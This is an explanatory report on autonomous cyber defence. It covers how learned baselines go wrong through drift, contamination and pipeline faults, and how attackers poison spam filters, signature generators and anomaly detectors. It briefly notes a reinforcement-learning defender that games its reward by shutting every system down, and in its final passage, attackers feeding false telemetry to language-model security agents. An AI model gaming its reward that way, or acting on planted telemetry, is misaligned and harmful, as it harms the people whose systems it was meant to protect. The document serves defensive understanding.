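# Cascading failures in autonomous cyber defence: how a wrong picture of normal activity becomes automated harm

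## How automated cyber defence works

Automated cyber defence is software that monitors a computer network for signs of attack and responds to what it detects, for example by cutting a machine off from the network or locking an account. It is called autonomous cyber defence when the software acts without waiting for a person's approval. Many such systems learn a baseline, a description of the network's normal activity, and treat departures from it as possible attacks.

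Organisations adopt these systems largely because their security staff cannot keep up with the alarms. Large organisations usually have a security operations centre, a team that monitors the network and handles alarms. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) cites a global study in which such teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67 per cent of them for lack of time. Organisations also want defences that act at machine speed, which here means within milliseconds to minutes, faster than a person can assess and approve the action. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) points out that an automated defender loses this advantage if it has to wait for approval at every step. Specialists disagree about how often defenders need machine speed.

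### From event to action

An invented hospital group has 10,000 machines, including ward workstations, scanners, laboratory analysers, servers that hold patient records and servers that check passwords. At two in the morning, a server in the radiology department connects to dozens of machines it has never contacted and starts copying files. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that an attacker can demand payment, can look like this, but so can legitimate work. In this case, a technician has scheduled the first transfer of scans to the group's new archive for the quiet hours.

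Automated cyber defence starts with logs. The radiology server, the firewall and the password servers each write one, and a security information and event management (SIEM) platform gathers them in one place. ASD's ACSC's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian government's cyber security centre, lists several ways this step can go wrong. Products may label the same information differently, such as "src_ip" and "sourceAddress" for a sender's address. Timestamps may not match across time zones. If only 10 of an organisation's 12 Active Directory servers (which check who may log in to a Windows network) send their logs, the platform has a blind spot over the other two. The hospital's logs also have a gap, because the archive transfer is in the technician's calendar but not in any log.

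Next the software compares the event with the baseline. In the simplest case the baseline is an average and a measure of spread. Say the radiology server normally contacts 12 other machines an hour, with a standard deviation of 3, which is roughly how far a typical hour strays from the average. Tonight it contacts 60. The anomaly score is then

(60 − 12) / 3 = 16,

or sixteen standard deviations above normal. Working products combine many more signals than this, but the toy version already shows what such a score can and cannot express. It measures how rare the event is for that server. It does not give the probability of an attack, and ransomware that contacted 60 machines would earn exactly the same 16 as the archive transfer.

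The software treats any score above a set threshold as an attack. With the threshold at 6, that means contacting more than 30 machines in an hour. A lower threshold would catch quieter intruders but produce more false positives (legitimate activity flagged as malicious), while a higher one would miss more real attacks. ASD's ACSC describes both errors, and adds that security teams more often err towards collecting too much data, which makes good rules harder to write and overwhelms staff with false alarms.

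Crossing the threshold triggers an enforcement action, a step that changes what a machine, account or connection may do. A second platform, for security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR), carries out the action by following a playbook, a list of steps that staff wrote beforehand for that type of incident. Under the hospital's playbook for suspected ransomware, the platform isolates the server. This stops the archive transfer, which does no harm, but it also stops the server from delivering scans to the emergency department.

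ASD's ACSC warns that a badly configured or badly maintained SOAR platform may mistake regular behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. Elsewhere, ASD's ACSC (2025) says that automated action must not impede the people responding to an incident. At the hospital, this would happen if the technician on call could no longer reach the isolated server from home. Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, writes that automated containment systems "do not consistently account for system-level impact" (quoted on longform.social). A student paper is weak evidence by itself, but the simple detector above does have this flaw, because the calculation that produced its score of 16 did not include what the hospital would lose without that server.

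### What each action would do to the hospital

The harm from isolating one machine by mistake depends almost entirely on which machine it is. A nurse who loses a ward workstation can walk to the next desk, but if the scan server is isolated, every radiologist in the group has to wait. Microsoft's Defender security suite can isolate machines automatically. Microsoft describes a form of isolation that lasts for a limited time and blocks most traffic, but keeps the machine connected to the security services that investigators need.

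To block an address, firewalls or other machines stop traffic to and from it. If the address belongs to an attacker's server abroad, the hospital loses nothing. But several machines can share one address. An outlying clinic with 300 computers might reach the main site through a single address, and blocking it would cut all 300 off from that site.

Revoking an account affects its user wherever they log in. Microsoft's "disable user" action can suspend an account in both Active Directory and Entra ID, the company's cloud directory, so a surgeon whose account was suspended would lose access to email and patient records on every machine. Disabling an account used by software is worse because the failure is harder to notice. If the account that software uses to send blood results from the laboratory to the wards stops working, the results stop arriving while every machine involved still appears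 healthy.

Pushing a rule to 10,000 machines applies one judgement to all of them. Suppose the rule blocks a program because it resembles an attacker's tool, but the program prints labels for drug doses. Printing then stops in every pharmacy and on every ward at once. Vendors sell this reach as the main benefit. Microsoft advertises that when its software detects the start of an attack on one device, it stops the attack there and protects all the organisation's other devices at the same time. A hospital would want this response to real ransomware.

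### Four types of defender

Defenders differ in which links of the chain people wrote and which links the software learned.

In systems built on fixed rules, people wrote every rule. Any technician can read and correct a rule such as "Lock an account after ten wrong passwords in a minute". According to Mohsin and colleagues, early security centres that used such rules were prone to false positives and poor at catching new kinds of attack. A fixed rule doesn't depend on a learned baseline that could be wrong, but a badly written rule can do similar damage.

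A learned anomaly detector, like the hospital's, works out its baseline from data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes this baseline as a statistical picture of "normal" that is only as complete as the data behind it. In most installations, only the baseline is learned, and a fixed playbook determines the action. Some learned detectors use more than a baseline. Microsoft's automatic disruption combines several kinds of model and draws on past incidents and threat intelligence as well as activity records. An error there could therefore come from a misread attack pattern rather than from a wrong picture of normal activity on the network.

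A reinforcement-learning defender is an agent that learns which actions to take by trying them in a simulated network. A formula called the reward scores the results, and over many rounds the agent comes to favour actions that score well. The simulations have been small. Lohn and colleagues describe a 2022-era competition, the second CAGE challenge, in which the network had 13 computers and the defender could choose among 158 actions, of which the winning entry considered only 36. They also describe how an agent with a carelessly designed reward, such as one whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, can succeed by turning all the systems off. Agents of that period also struggled when the simulated network changed even slightly, which matters for a hospital that adds and retires machines every week.

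The newest type is the language-model agent, which uses a large language model to interpret logs, plan an investigation and operate other software. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with older monitoring that checks alerts against fixed thresholds. An agent can keep track of context across events, widen its search to related users and machines, and fetch more logs before acting. At the hospital, an agent with access to the technician's calendar might find the archive transfer and leave the server alone, which a threshold on connection counts could not do. This freedom also makes the agent harder to predict. Lazer and colleagues rate fully autonomous agents as very high risk and hard to audit, and they name cascading failure among the dangers.

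### Where people come in

A person can approve an action before it happens, veto it while it is under way, or review it afterwards. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* summarises a similar scale from the August 2026 interim advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). People are "in the loop" when they approve actions first and "on the loop" when they monitor the system and can intervene. "Out of the loop" means that the system runs with no human review, so a hospital that checks its logs every morning has slightly more oversight than that.

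If the hospital requires approval, a radiology server flagged at two in the morning keeps running until the on-call technician wakes up and checks it. The delay is harmless if the traffic is the archive transfer, but could be disastrous if it is ransomware. Under a veto arrangement, the server goes offline at once, and staff can restore it within minutes if someone is at the console. With review afterwards, the server stays offline until the emergency department calls to report the problem. Only the last two arrangements count as autonomous cyber defence, because the software acts without waiting for a person.

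One product can wait for staff approval before some actions and take others without it. Microsoft lets security staff approve or reject pending actions in its automated investigation tools, while its automatic disruption acts first and staff release machines and re-enable accounts after investigating, as Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains.

Ghanem proposes choosing the form of human oversight for each action, based mainly on whether the action can be reversed. The system may block a source subject to a human veto if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a production machine on the same terms only if the organisation has tested automatic restoration; otherwise a person should approve the isolation first. An accountable person must always sign off on retraining the detector on new data, because an attacker may have shaped the data.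 Ghanem gives reasons for this design but reports no trial of it on a working network.

### What is in use and what is still research

Whether autonomous cyber defence already exists depends on the definition. In June 2023 Lohn and colleagues found no system in operational use, but they meant agents that choose freely among many high-impact actions across a network. Companies already sell narrower software that detects a suspected attack and contains it without human approval. Microsoft's automatic disruption is generally available for accounts in Active Directory and Entra ID, with some newer actions still in preview. Microsoft claims a confidence level of 99 per cent or more for containment, based on its own production data, and defines this as precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks. Even at 99 per cent, one containment in a hundred would hit something legitimate, and the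 figure gives every containment equal weight, however many people depend on the machine. Customers can exempt particular machines and accounts, though Microsoft advises against it.

Outside such products, machine learning is used mostly for detection. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) describes machine learning as mature for identifying abnormal behaviour, but says automated response traditionally relies on rule-based playbooks. Frazer-Nash, an engineering consultancy, led a three-year British defence research programme on reinforcement-learning defenders, so it has an interest in extending machine learning to response. The programme ended in March 2025 with a demonstration on a representative military industrial control system, still some way from routine use.

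Language-model agents are used for related work. Lazer and colleagues list commercial assistants that help staff sort phishing reports and investigate incidents. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a British pilot in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search public code for weaknesses. They identified 407 findings in a month, and the model usage cost £13,000. The agents took no enforcement action, and in one team a member checked every line and escalated findings by hand. The NCSC and its international partners recommend agents in general only for low-risk tasks, according to New Business's summary of their guidance. *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Britain's planned Cyber Shield, a national network of attacking and defending agents, is so far a roadmap.

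In 2026, the hospital's system would realistically be a learned detector connected to a set of fast, fairly simple actions. A false alarm at the radiology server grows into a failure of the whole group only if several conditions are met. The baseline must be mislearned, meaning that it no longer matches legitimate activity because of bad data, a change in the network, a software fault or manipulation. The mismatch must be large enough to push legitimate activity over the threshold, and the software must have authority to act before anyone approves. The harm must then spread, either because one fault makes many machines err in the same way at once (a common-mode error) or because each part that stops causes others to stop (a cascading failure). Finally, staff must fail to understand and reverse the action before it disrupts care. If the software lacks authority to act, a false alarm only adds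 to a technician's work. The hospital may still have an outage without a mislearned baseline, for instance from a faulty software update, and the two kinds of outage would look the same to ward staff.

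## How a defence system learns what is normal, and learns it wrongly

The hospital detector's baseline for the radiology server was an average of 12 machines contacted per hour, with a standard deviation of 3. The software calculated these numbers from the server's past activity and recalculates them as new logs arrive, so they are useful only while that past activity resembles what the server legitimately does now. Otherwise, the baseline can be too lenient and let attacks through, or too strict and produce false positives, which an autonomous system turns into blocked connections and isolated machines.

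### Self and non-self

An early version of the idea came from immunology. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) treated computer security as the problem of telling "self" from "other". Its method, modelled on the way the body produces T cells, cuts the protected data into short strings, then generates random strings and discards any that match the data. The remaining strings become detectors. Because they match nothing in the original data, a later match means the data has changed. In one experiment, 46 detectors guarded 128 strings and caught a single random change 84.3 per cent of the time.

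The method works only if the data is uncorrupted when the software makes its detectors and stays fairly stable afterwards. Nearly every accidental cause of a mislearned baseline violates one of these conditions.

Two years later, Stephanie Forrest's group moved from stored files to running programs. Earlier systems had kept statistical profiles of users, but *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) profiled system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file. The group recorded which calls followed which in the mail program sendmail. More than 1.5 million calls reduced to about 1,500 patterns, which were enough to distinguish sendmail from other ordinary programs. The group wrote 112 test messages instead of recording real mail, which might have missed some legitimate variations and so caused false positives. They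 also noted that too narrow a definition of self produces false alarms while too broad a definition tolerates attacks, a trade-off that every later system has faced.

### From logs to a threshold

A learned detector first turns raw logs into features, which are measurable properties such as the number of machines a server contacts per hour. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for monitoring logins, based on work at the American bank Wells Fargo. For each user and device, the software counts the applications, network addresses, devices and types of request over the past 14 days, and calculates the share of logins that succeeded. Those 14 days are the training window, the period of past activity that the software treats as normal.

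A running average does the same job without a fixed window:

m(t) = (1 − w) m(t − 1) + w x(t)

Here x(t) is the newest observation, m(t − 1) is the average before it arrived, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. With hourly data and w = 0.1, an observation loses half its influence in about seven hours. With w = 0.01 that takes almost three days. The software can update the spread in the same way, by averaging squared distances from the mean:

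v(t) = (1 − w) v(t − 1) + w (x(t) − m(t − 1))²

The standard deviation is the square root of v. The software scores each new hour against the old values before it updates them.

After scoring the hour of the archive transfer, the hospital's software either adds that hour to the baseline or leaves it out. If it adds the hour with w = 0.1, the average rises from 12 to 16.8 and the standard deviation from 3 to 15.4. The alarm limit, six standard deviations above the average, then rises from 30 machines an hour to 109, so ransomware that contacted 100 machines in the next hour would raise no alarm. If the software leaves the hour out, the next archive transfer triggers the same isolation. With a more robust measure of spread, one extreme hour would raise the limit less. Ghantasala and colleagues use medians, which one extreme value hardly moves, when they compare a user with others in the same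 role.

The threshold depends partly on staffing. In the same design, a team that can review ten alerts a day sets the threshold so that about ten cases a day exceed it. OPSWAT's *ML Anomaly Detections*, the manual for a commercial network monitor, gives default thresholds that flag roughly 1 to 2 per cent of events, which the company considers manageable.

*Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper by Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, explains why machine learning was harder to apply to intrusion detection than to many other tasks. Attacks are rare, errors have serious consequences, and operators need to know what an alarm means. The "closed world" is the assumption that the training examples cover everything normal, so anything outside them must be hostile. A later test by Ghantasala and colleagues supports this caution. They ran a reduced version of their detector on real login records from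 Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which testers had staged attacks. The detector scored a randomly chosen attack day above a randomly chosen ordinary day 73 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for a rule that only counted new destinations.

### Unrepresentative and contaminated training data

Software that learns normal activity from one week of data can miss patterns that take longer to repeat. Dynatrace, whose product monitors application performance rather than security, waits a week before it alerts on unusual traffic because it assumes that most business traffic follows daily and weekly patterns. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) covers 995 days of traffic on the network that serves Czech research and public institutions. For 96.8 per cent of the institutions, the yearly pattern was stronger than the weekly one, and a forecasting model could use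 it only if its training data covered a full year.

A baseline is too strict if work has picked up since it was learned, and too lenient if work has slackened. Activity at a hospital may vary less over the year than on academic networks, which have unusually marked terms and holidays, but a detector trained in August still has no data from a winter with full wards.

The evidence that a longer baseline window would help is mixed. Koumar and colleagues found that extra years of data did not generally make point forecasts more accurate. In the Los Alamos test, a 7-day window separated attack days from ordinary ones slightly better than a 14-day window, and a 21-day window did worse than either. The test had only 60 attack days, so these differences may be noise. But a long window also keeps obsolete behaviour in the baseline, which may reduce accuracy.

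New employees have almost no history. Ghantasala and colleagues fill the gap with data from people in the same role:

blended baseline = n/(n + k) × own baseline + k/(n + k) × role baseline

where n is the number of events so far and k sets how fast the person's own record takes over. With k = 30, a nurse with 10 logins gets a baseline that is one quarter personal and three quarters average nurse. That works for a typical nurse. For a nurse who spends half the week on a research trial it is too strict at first.

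Contamination means that the training window contains activity that does not belong in it. It usually makes the detector too lenient, because the software learns to treat an attack as normal. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on data from a water-treatment testbed. They trained 11 detectors on normal records, then repeated the training after adding attack records equal to between 1 and 10 per cent of the normal ones. Contamination can also happen by accident, for instance when someone forgets to label an incident, records its start and end times wrongly or merges two archives carelessly.

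Contamination did the most harm to detectors that judge a record by its distance from its neighbours, because a new attack then has old attacks close by in the "normal" data. Several simpler methods held up fairly well, and a detector's score on clean data did not predict how well it would perform on contaminated data. Adding random noise to normal records did much less harm, although the experiment used only one, fairly small, level of noise. The thresholds also came from clean data, which an organisation with a contaminated archive probably lacks.

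Airlock, which sells a detector for web applications, tells customers to train it only on legitimate traffic. This is sound advice, but following it requires customers to reliably identify legitimate traffic, which is part of what they need the detector for.

### Concept drift

A baseline that was accurate when it was trained can become wrong as the network changes. Concept drift is change over time in what legitimate activity looks like. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) distinguishes abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and describes abrupt drift as the easiest to detect.

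A running average copes well with gradual drift but not with abrupt change. If activity rises steadily by d per hour, the average trails behind by d/w. Suppose the radiology server contacts 0.01 more machines each hour, or about seven a month. With w = 0.01 the average trails by one machine, far too little to reach a threshold 18 machines above it. But if new scanner software suddenly makes the server contact 40 machines an hour, the first hour scores (40 − 12) / 3 = 9.3, which is over the threshold, and the hospital loses its scan server.

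Software updates cause this kind of jump. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes a legitimate update to a parking service. Before the update, the service used between 22 and 52 per cent of its processor capacity. Afterwards, usage swung between zero and nearly 100 per cent. The system recommended retraining only once three separate monitors had all detected drift, which took about ten minutes. That is quick for a retraining decision, but it would be far too slow to protect the service from a defence that isolates machines within seconds.

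Ordinary business events also change activity on a network. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared detection methods in a simulated company of 200 people, and its tests included a service launch, a reorganisation and a holiday. The ranking of the methods remained stable under these changes. But every method could have become less accurate without altering the ranking, so the result does not show how many extra false positives such changes cause.

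On the real Czech network, Koumar and colleagues found that without retraining, a forecasting model's error rose by about 11.3 percentage points each quarter on a standard measure. They suggest retraining every two to three months. They tested forecasts, not a defence that blocks traffic, but many detectors raise an alarm when traffic strays too far from a forecast. As the forecast gets worse, more legitimate traffic will trigger alarms if the permitted distance stays fixed. Widening that distance to compensate lets attacks stray further from the forecast without raising an alarm.

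A trial before purchase might not reveal the problem. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) compared attack classifiers that used different sets of features on the same network data. Their accuracy was about equal at first but later diverged, and one feature set proved much more stable than the other.

Drift can also make a system too lenient. If a ward closes and the radiology server's normal traffic falls to four machines an hour, an intruder can avoid detection by staying below the old limit until the baseline adjusts. A baseline that updates itself can also come to treat unauthorised behaviour as normal. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) demonstrates this on software agents that delegate tasks to one another. As an agent's behaviour slowly moved away from what its owner had authorised, the anomaly score rose to 0.388. It then fell to 0.270,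 although the agent had not returned to its old behaviour, because the rolling baseline had absorbed the new one. An attacker can exploit this by changing behaviour slowly, which is one form of poisoning.

Some of the steepest recorded declines are in a different kind of detector, classifiers that learn from labelled examples of malicious and harmless apps. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware, tested one that missed 1.47 per cent of malware from the period it had trained on and 64.10 per cent from the years furthest from that period. The classifier became too lenient as the attacks changed. These figures show how quickly learned defences can become outdated, but not how often a baseline of normal activity will produce false positives.

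Monitoring for drift helps, but it also produces more false alarms. Ghantasala and colleagues recalibrate their threshold when a measure called the population stability index shows that recent anomaly scores differ from earlier ones. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tested the same index on census-style income data and found frequent false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200 records. A small clinic might not produce 200 logins between checks, and would then keep adjusting a detector that was working properly.

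### Rare legitimate events

Migrations, annual backups and emergencies fall outside most training windows, so a detector is usually too strict when they happen. If the software then adds these events to its baseline, the detector may be too lenient for a while, as the archive transfer showed.

According to OPSWAT's manual, a new service or a network migration can get a high anomaly score until the detector has learned it. The detector keeps 128 recent data points in each of its 20 decision trees and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. Customers can lengthen this memory, but a new service then looks anomalous for longer. A shorter memory lets the detector adapt sooner but makes its scores less stable.

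Better forecasting helps with events that recur. *Enhancing Anomaly Resilience in Research Networks* (2026) ranks forecasting models by how closely they fit normal traffic, with a separate measure for the largest errors. The reasoning is that a correctly predicted burst sets off no alarm. But no model can predict the hospital's first archive transfer from the server's history, because that history contains nothing similar.

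People can tell a defence system about planned events that are missing from its history. Ghantasala and colleagues keep a store of organisational context, such as planned migrations and a finance team's end-of-quarter jobs, and filter out that activity before it becomes an alert. Airlock lets customers exempt an application from automatic responses while the detector continues to log its anomalies. OPSWAT ships its monitor with a list of known infrastructure whose scores it reduces or ignores, and warns that switching the list off roughly quadruples the number of alerts. This suggests that much of the "learned" picture of normal activity in such a product depends on exceptions that people wrote. An intruder can hide in the activity each exception covers, and an exception helps only if somebody remembers to enter it, so the technician's calendar did not protect the radiology server.

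When a network link fails unexpectedly, traffic moves to other links, which then carry far more than usual. Nokia's *Do baselines and thresholds work to protect critical, unpredictable IP networks* warns that this shift can set off defences against flooding attacks and disrupt valid traffic. Nokia sells an alternative to these defences, so it has an interest in stressing their faults, but the mechanism is plausible. The false positives also come at a bad time, when the network has already lost some of its capacity.

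### Faults in the data pipeline

Records of network traffic can be wrong even when the network is behaving normally. Koumar and colleagues listed 13 monitoring outages over about four and a half years, the longest lasting almost 16 days. From 21 May to 4 June 2024, one of their monitoring probes lost part of its capacity, and recorded traffic fell to about 43 per cent of its usual level. This fault was harder to notice than a total outage because the recorded traffic never reached zero.

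That fault lasted two weeks, as long as the training window in the Wells Fargo design. During the fault, a detector on that network would have been too slow to flag large transfers, because it would have received less than half of the traffic. A detector retrained on those two weeks would then have flagged ordinary traffic too readily after the repair, when traffic returned at 2.3 times the learned level. Koumar and colleagues marked the period in their data so that nobody would mistake the recovery for a real change. A system that retrains every night needs such periods marked in its training data too.

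Smaller faults have similar effects. When clocks go back in autumn, one local hour occurs twice, which creates false gaps that Koumar and colleagues had to separate from real outages. If two password servers have never sent their logs, as in the Australian example of a blind spot, the detector misses attacks there. Once they are connected, all their logins are new to the detector, so it is suddenly too strict. Bad data can also stop a detector from working without changing any baseline, as an oversized feature file did at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

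### When blocking changes what the system learns

The errors described so far come from outside the defence system, but a system that acts on its own judgements can also corrupt its own training data.

The Wells Fargo rule, described by Ghantasala and colleagues, keeps flagged events out of the baseline until someone has resolved them. Otherwise, the activity of an intruder present during the training window would be treated as normal. Events that an expert confirms as harmless go back in. OPSWAT's detector learns from every event, whether or not it raised an alert, so a persistent intruder's traffic could in time be treated as normal. The Wells Fargo rule avoids that danger, but if nobody reviews the flagged events, the software learns only from activity it already considered normal.

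A hypothetical calculation, not based on any real product, shows where that can lead. It assumes that all the traffic is legitimate and that its values always follow a standard normal curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system is given the correct mean but has to estimate the standard deviation. It blocks everything more than 2 estimated standard deviations above or below the mean, then re-estimates the standard deviation from the traffic that passed. Nobody reviews the blocked traffic.

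The system begins with the correct estimate, so its limit is 2 and it blocks 4.6 per cent of the traffic. The values that passed have lost their extremes, and their standard deviation is only 0.88. Twice 0.88 is 1.76, which becomes the next limit. In general, if the current limit is a, the variance of what passes is

s² = 1 − 2a φ(a) / (2Φ(a) − 1)

where φ(a) is the height of the normal curve at a and Φ(a) is the share of values below a. The next limit is 2s.

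| Round | Limit | Legitimate traffic blocked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 1.64 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 11.5 |
| Eventually | 1.45 | 14.7 |

The amount of blocking more than triples, even though the traffic does not change. This would look like a growing attack to an operator who saw only the system's own reports.

The limit stops shrinking at about 1.45 because the standard deviation of what passes is then exactly half the limit, so doubling it gives the same limit again. The outcome depends heavily on the multiplier. With a multiplier of 3 instead of 2, blocking rises only from 0.27 to about 0.31 per cent, which few people would notice. At about 1.73 (the square root of 3) or below, the limit keeps shrinking towards zero until the system blocks practically everything. Real network traffic has more extreme values than a normal curve, so the figures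 for a working system would differ.

The loop can be broken or corrected for in several ways. A statistician who knew the cutoff could correct the estimate, in this case by dividing it by 0.88, though the correction is only as good as the assumed curve. Ghantasala and colleagues return harmless events to the baseline after review, and they allow automatic action only where it does not restrict anyone's access. Learning from every event, as OPSWAT's detector does, also breaks the loop as long as the product only raises alerts. This works less well once a firewall starts blocking traffic. The software can log the first packet of a blocked transfer, but the rest never crosses the network, so the detector cannot learn from it.

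## How attackers can turn a defence system against its owner

Attackers can send some of the network traffic from which a detector learns. Poisoning is the deliberate manipulation of the data from which a system learns. An attacker may use it to make an attack look normal, so that nobody notices files leaving the radiology server, or to make normal activity look like an attack, so that the hospital's own software isolates the server. In the second case, the attacker doesn't need to break into the server, because the software is already authorised to cut it off.

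Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, call these integrity and availability attacks. They also distinguish poisoning, which changes what a system learns, from attacks that feed misleading input to a system that has already been trained. An availability attack without poisoning can be very simple. If a fixed rule locks an account after ten wrong passwords, anyone who can reach the login page can lock out a surgeon. The effects of poisoning tend to last longer, since the system may keep blocking legitimate activity after the attacker has left.

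### Allergy attacks

In the early 2000s, worms (programs that copy themselves from machine to machine) spread faster than people could write rules to block them, so researchers built software to write the rules. The software picked out machines that behaved suspiciously, looked for strings of bytes that recurred in their traffic, and used those strings as signatures. A filter at the edge of the network then blocked any traffic that contained a signature.

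*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an outsider could choose what was blocked by software that generates its own attack signatures. The attacker's machines first behave suspiciously and then send traffic that resembles legitimate requests. The software writes a signature for those requests and blocks everyone who makes them, much as an allergic immune system reacts to something harmless.

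Chung and Mok tested the attack on a system called Autograph, using two attacking machines and requests for three pages on a University of Texas website. To make the attack harder, they first added the target requests to Autograph's list of strings it must never block. At every usable combination of settings, at least 8 of 10 rounds still produced a signature that blocked the target requests. Many of the signatures would have blocked all web requests from Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser. But Chung and Mok gave Autograph recordings of the attack traffic alone, without the scanning and stray worms found on the real internet. They argued that more attacking machines would overcome that noise. They also found weaknesses in the designs of several other systems, but did not run those systems.

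One defence is to check each new signature against a sample of normal traffic before using it, but Chung and Mok doubted that this would be fast enough. They also pointed out that an attacker can target traffic that doesn't exist yet. For example, many web addresses contain dates, so a signature that matches no traffic today could block news pages published next week. In a 2007 follow-up, they described two more advanced attacks that this check cannot stop if normal traffic has certain common characteristics.

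Researchers traced the weakness to software that ignores what the bytes in a signature do. Systems that learn only from confirmed break-ins are harder to fool because the attacker has to attempt a real break-in. This takes more effort and carries more risk, but the attack is still possible.

### Legitimate mail that looks like spam

Nelson and colleagues did something similar to SpamBayes, a spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. It learned from mail that was already sorted into spam and legitimate messages, and gave each word a raw score:

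score = s / (s + h)

where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. The attacker sends junk messages full of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these messages are spam, and in doing so raises the score of every ordinary word in them.

Suppose a hospital's filter has learned from 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 spam messages, and the word "biopsy" appears in five of the legitimate messages and none of the spam. Its spam score is 0. If the filter then learns 101 attack messages containing the word as spam, the score rises to 0.95. The same attack on a common word, found in 20 per cent of legitimate mail and 10 per cent of spam, would raise its score only from 0.33 to 0.37. Attackers can therefore poison rare words easily, and these words often identify a message as real work.

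In the experiment, attack messages that made up 1 per cent of the training mail caused the filter to misclassify 36 per cent of legitimate messages. But the attack messages were conspicuously long. When they made up 2 per cent of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages combined.

A more selective version of the attack aimed to suppress one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who used 300 messages against a 5,000-message inbox, and guessed 30 per cent of the words in the target email, changed the classification of 60 per cent of the 20 target emails.

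Nelson and colleagues' main defence was to train the filter with and without each new message and reject messages that made it noticeably worse. In a small test, this caught every message from the broad attack and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the selective attack, because that attack targets an email that has not yet arrived. Chung and Mok's attack exploits the same weakness by targeting future traffic.

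### How far an attacker can move a baseline

Autograph and SpamBayes learned what attacks look like, at least in part. The founding studies of poisoned baselines mostly concern hiding an attack rather than turning the defence against its owner.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, used data from Abilene, a network that connected American universities, to study a detector that learns how traffic on a large network's links normally rises and falls together. The attacker adds junk traffic so that the detector learns to accept larger swings. On clean data, the detector missed 4 per cent of attacks. Adding about 4 per cent more traffic to the links the attack would use doubled that rate, and adding 10 per cent raised it to 24 per cent. A slower version increased the volume by 5 per cent each week, and after three weeks the attack had an even chance of going undetected.

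Under moderate poisoning, the ordinary detector did little better than chance. The researchers' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, performed much better. It uses robust statistics, which limit the influence of extreme values. They left poisoning intended to cause false positives for later work. But if a detector can hardly distinguish attacks from normal traffic, its owner has to accept more missed attacks, more false positives or both.

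Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated how far an attacker can move a baseline. Their detector averages past activity to get a centre, and accepts anything within a fixed distance r of it. The attacker cannot alter old data but can add new points, each just inside the limit, that pull the centre in the desired direction. D is the distance the centre has moved, divided by r. If the attacker supplies all the new data, then after i points

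D = i/n

where n is the size of the training window. If the detector never forgets anything, D is at most ln(1 + i/n), where n is now the number of points at the start. Moving the centre by three times r would take 3,000 points with a fixed window of 1,000, but about 19,000 with unlimited memory that starts from 1,000 points. The price of unlimited memory is that the detector hardly adapts to legitimate change.

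The result is much better for the defender if the attacker supplies only a fraction ν of the data. The expected shift then never exceeds

ν / (1 − ν)

however long the attack continues. The hospital's running average with w = 0.01 follows the same rule as a window of 100. For simplicity, suppose that the alarm limit stays 18 machines above the average. An attacker who controlled every hourly reading could raise the average from 12 to 30 in 100 hours. With 5 per cent of the readings, the attacker could expect to raise it by less than one machine. Raising it by the full 18 would take control of at least half of them.

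A baseline that pools data from many machines is harder for an intruder to distort. An intruder in the radiology server influences every reading in that server's own baseline, but only a small part of a baseline built from all 10,000 machines. However, a pooled baseline fits each machine less well, so it produces more of the accidental false positives that individual baselines are meant to avoid.

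The bound applies to movement in any direction, so it also limits how far an attacker can push a baseline away from legitimate activity. But it assumes that the detector goes on accepting all legitimate data. As the centre moves, some legitimate activity falls outside the limit and stops pulling the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard: if the false positive rate exceeds a set level α, the system returns to a safe baseline and temporarily stops learning. The bound becomes

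(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With ν at 5 per cent and α at 1 per cent, the shift is still only about 6 per cent of r. But the safeguard requires someone to recognise false positives. A system that counts every block as a stopped attack would report a false-positive rate of zero even while it shut out legitimate users.

Kloft and Laskov also tested the attack on real web requests, with a window of 250 and an attacker who fully controlled the new data. Across 20 types of attack, the attacker never had to replace more than 35 per cent of the training points before the detector accepted the attack as normal.

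### False telemetry and language-model agents

Language-model agents give attackers a more direct route. These agents read telemetry, which includes logs, performance measurements and records of how requests move through a system. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that outsiders write some of this telemetry, because an accurate log records whatever file names and request details they send. An attacker can therefore give an agent false information as it makes a decision, without first corrupting its learned baseline of normal activity.

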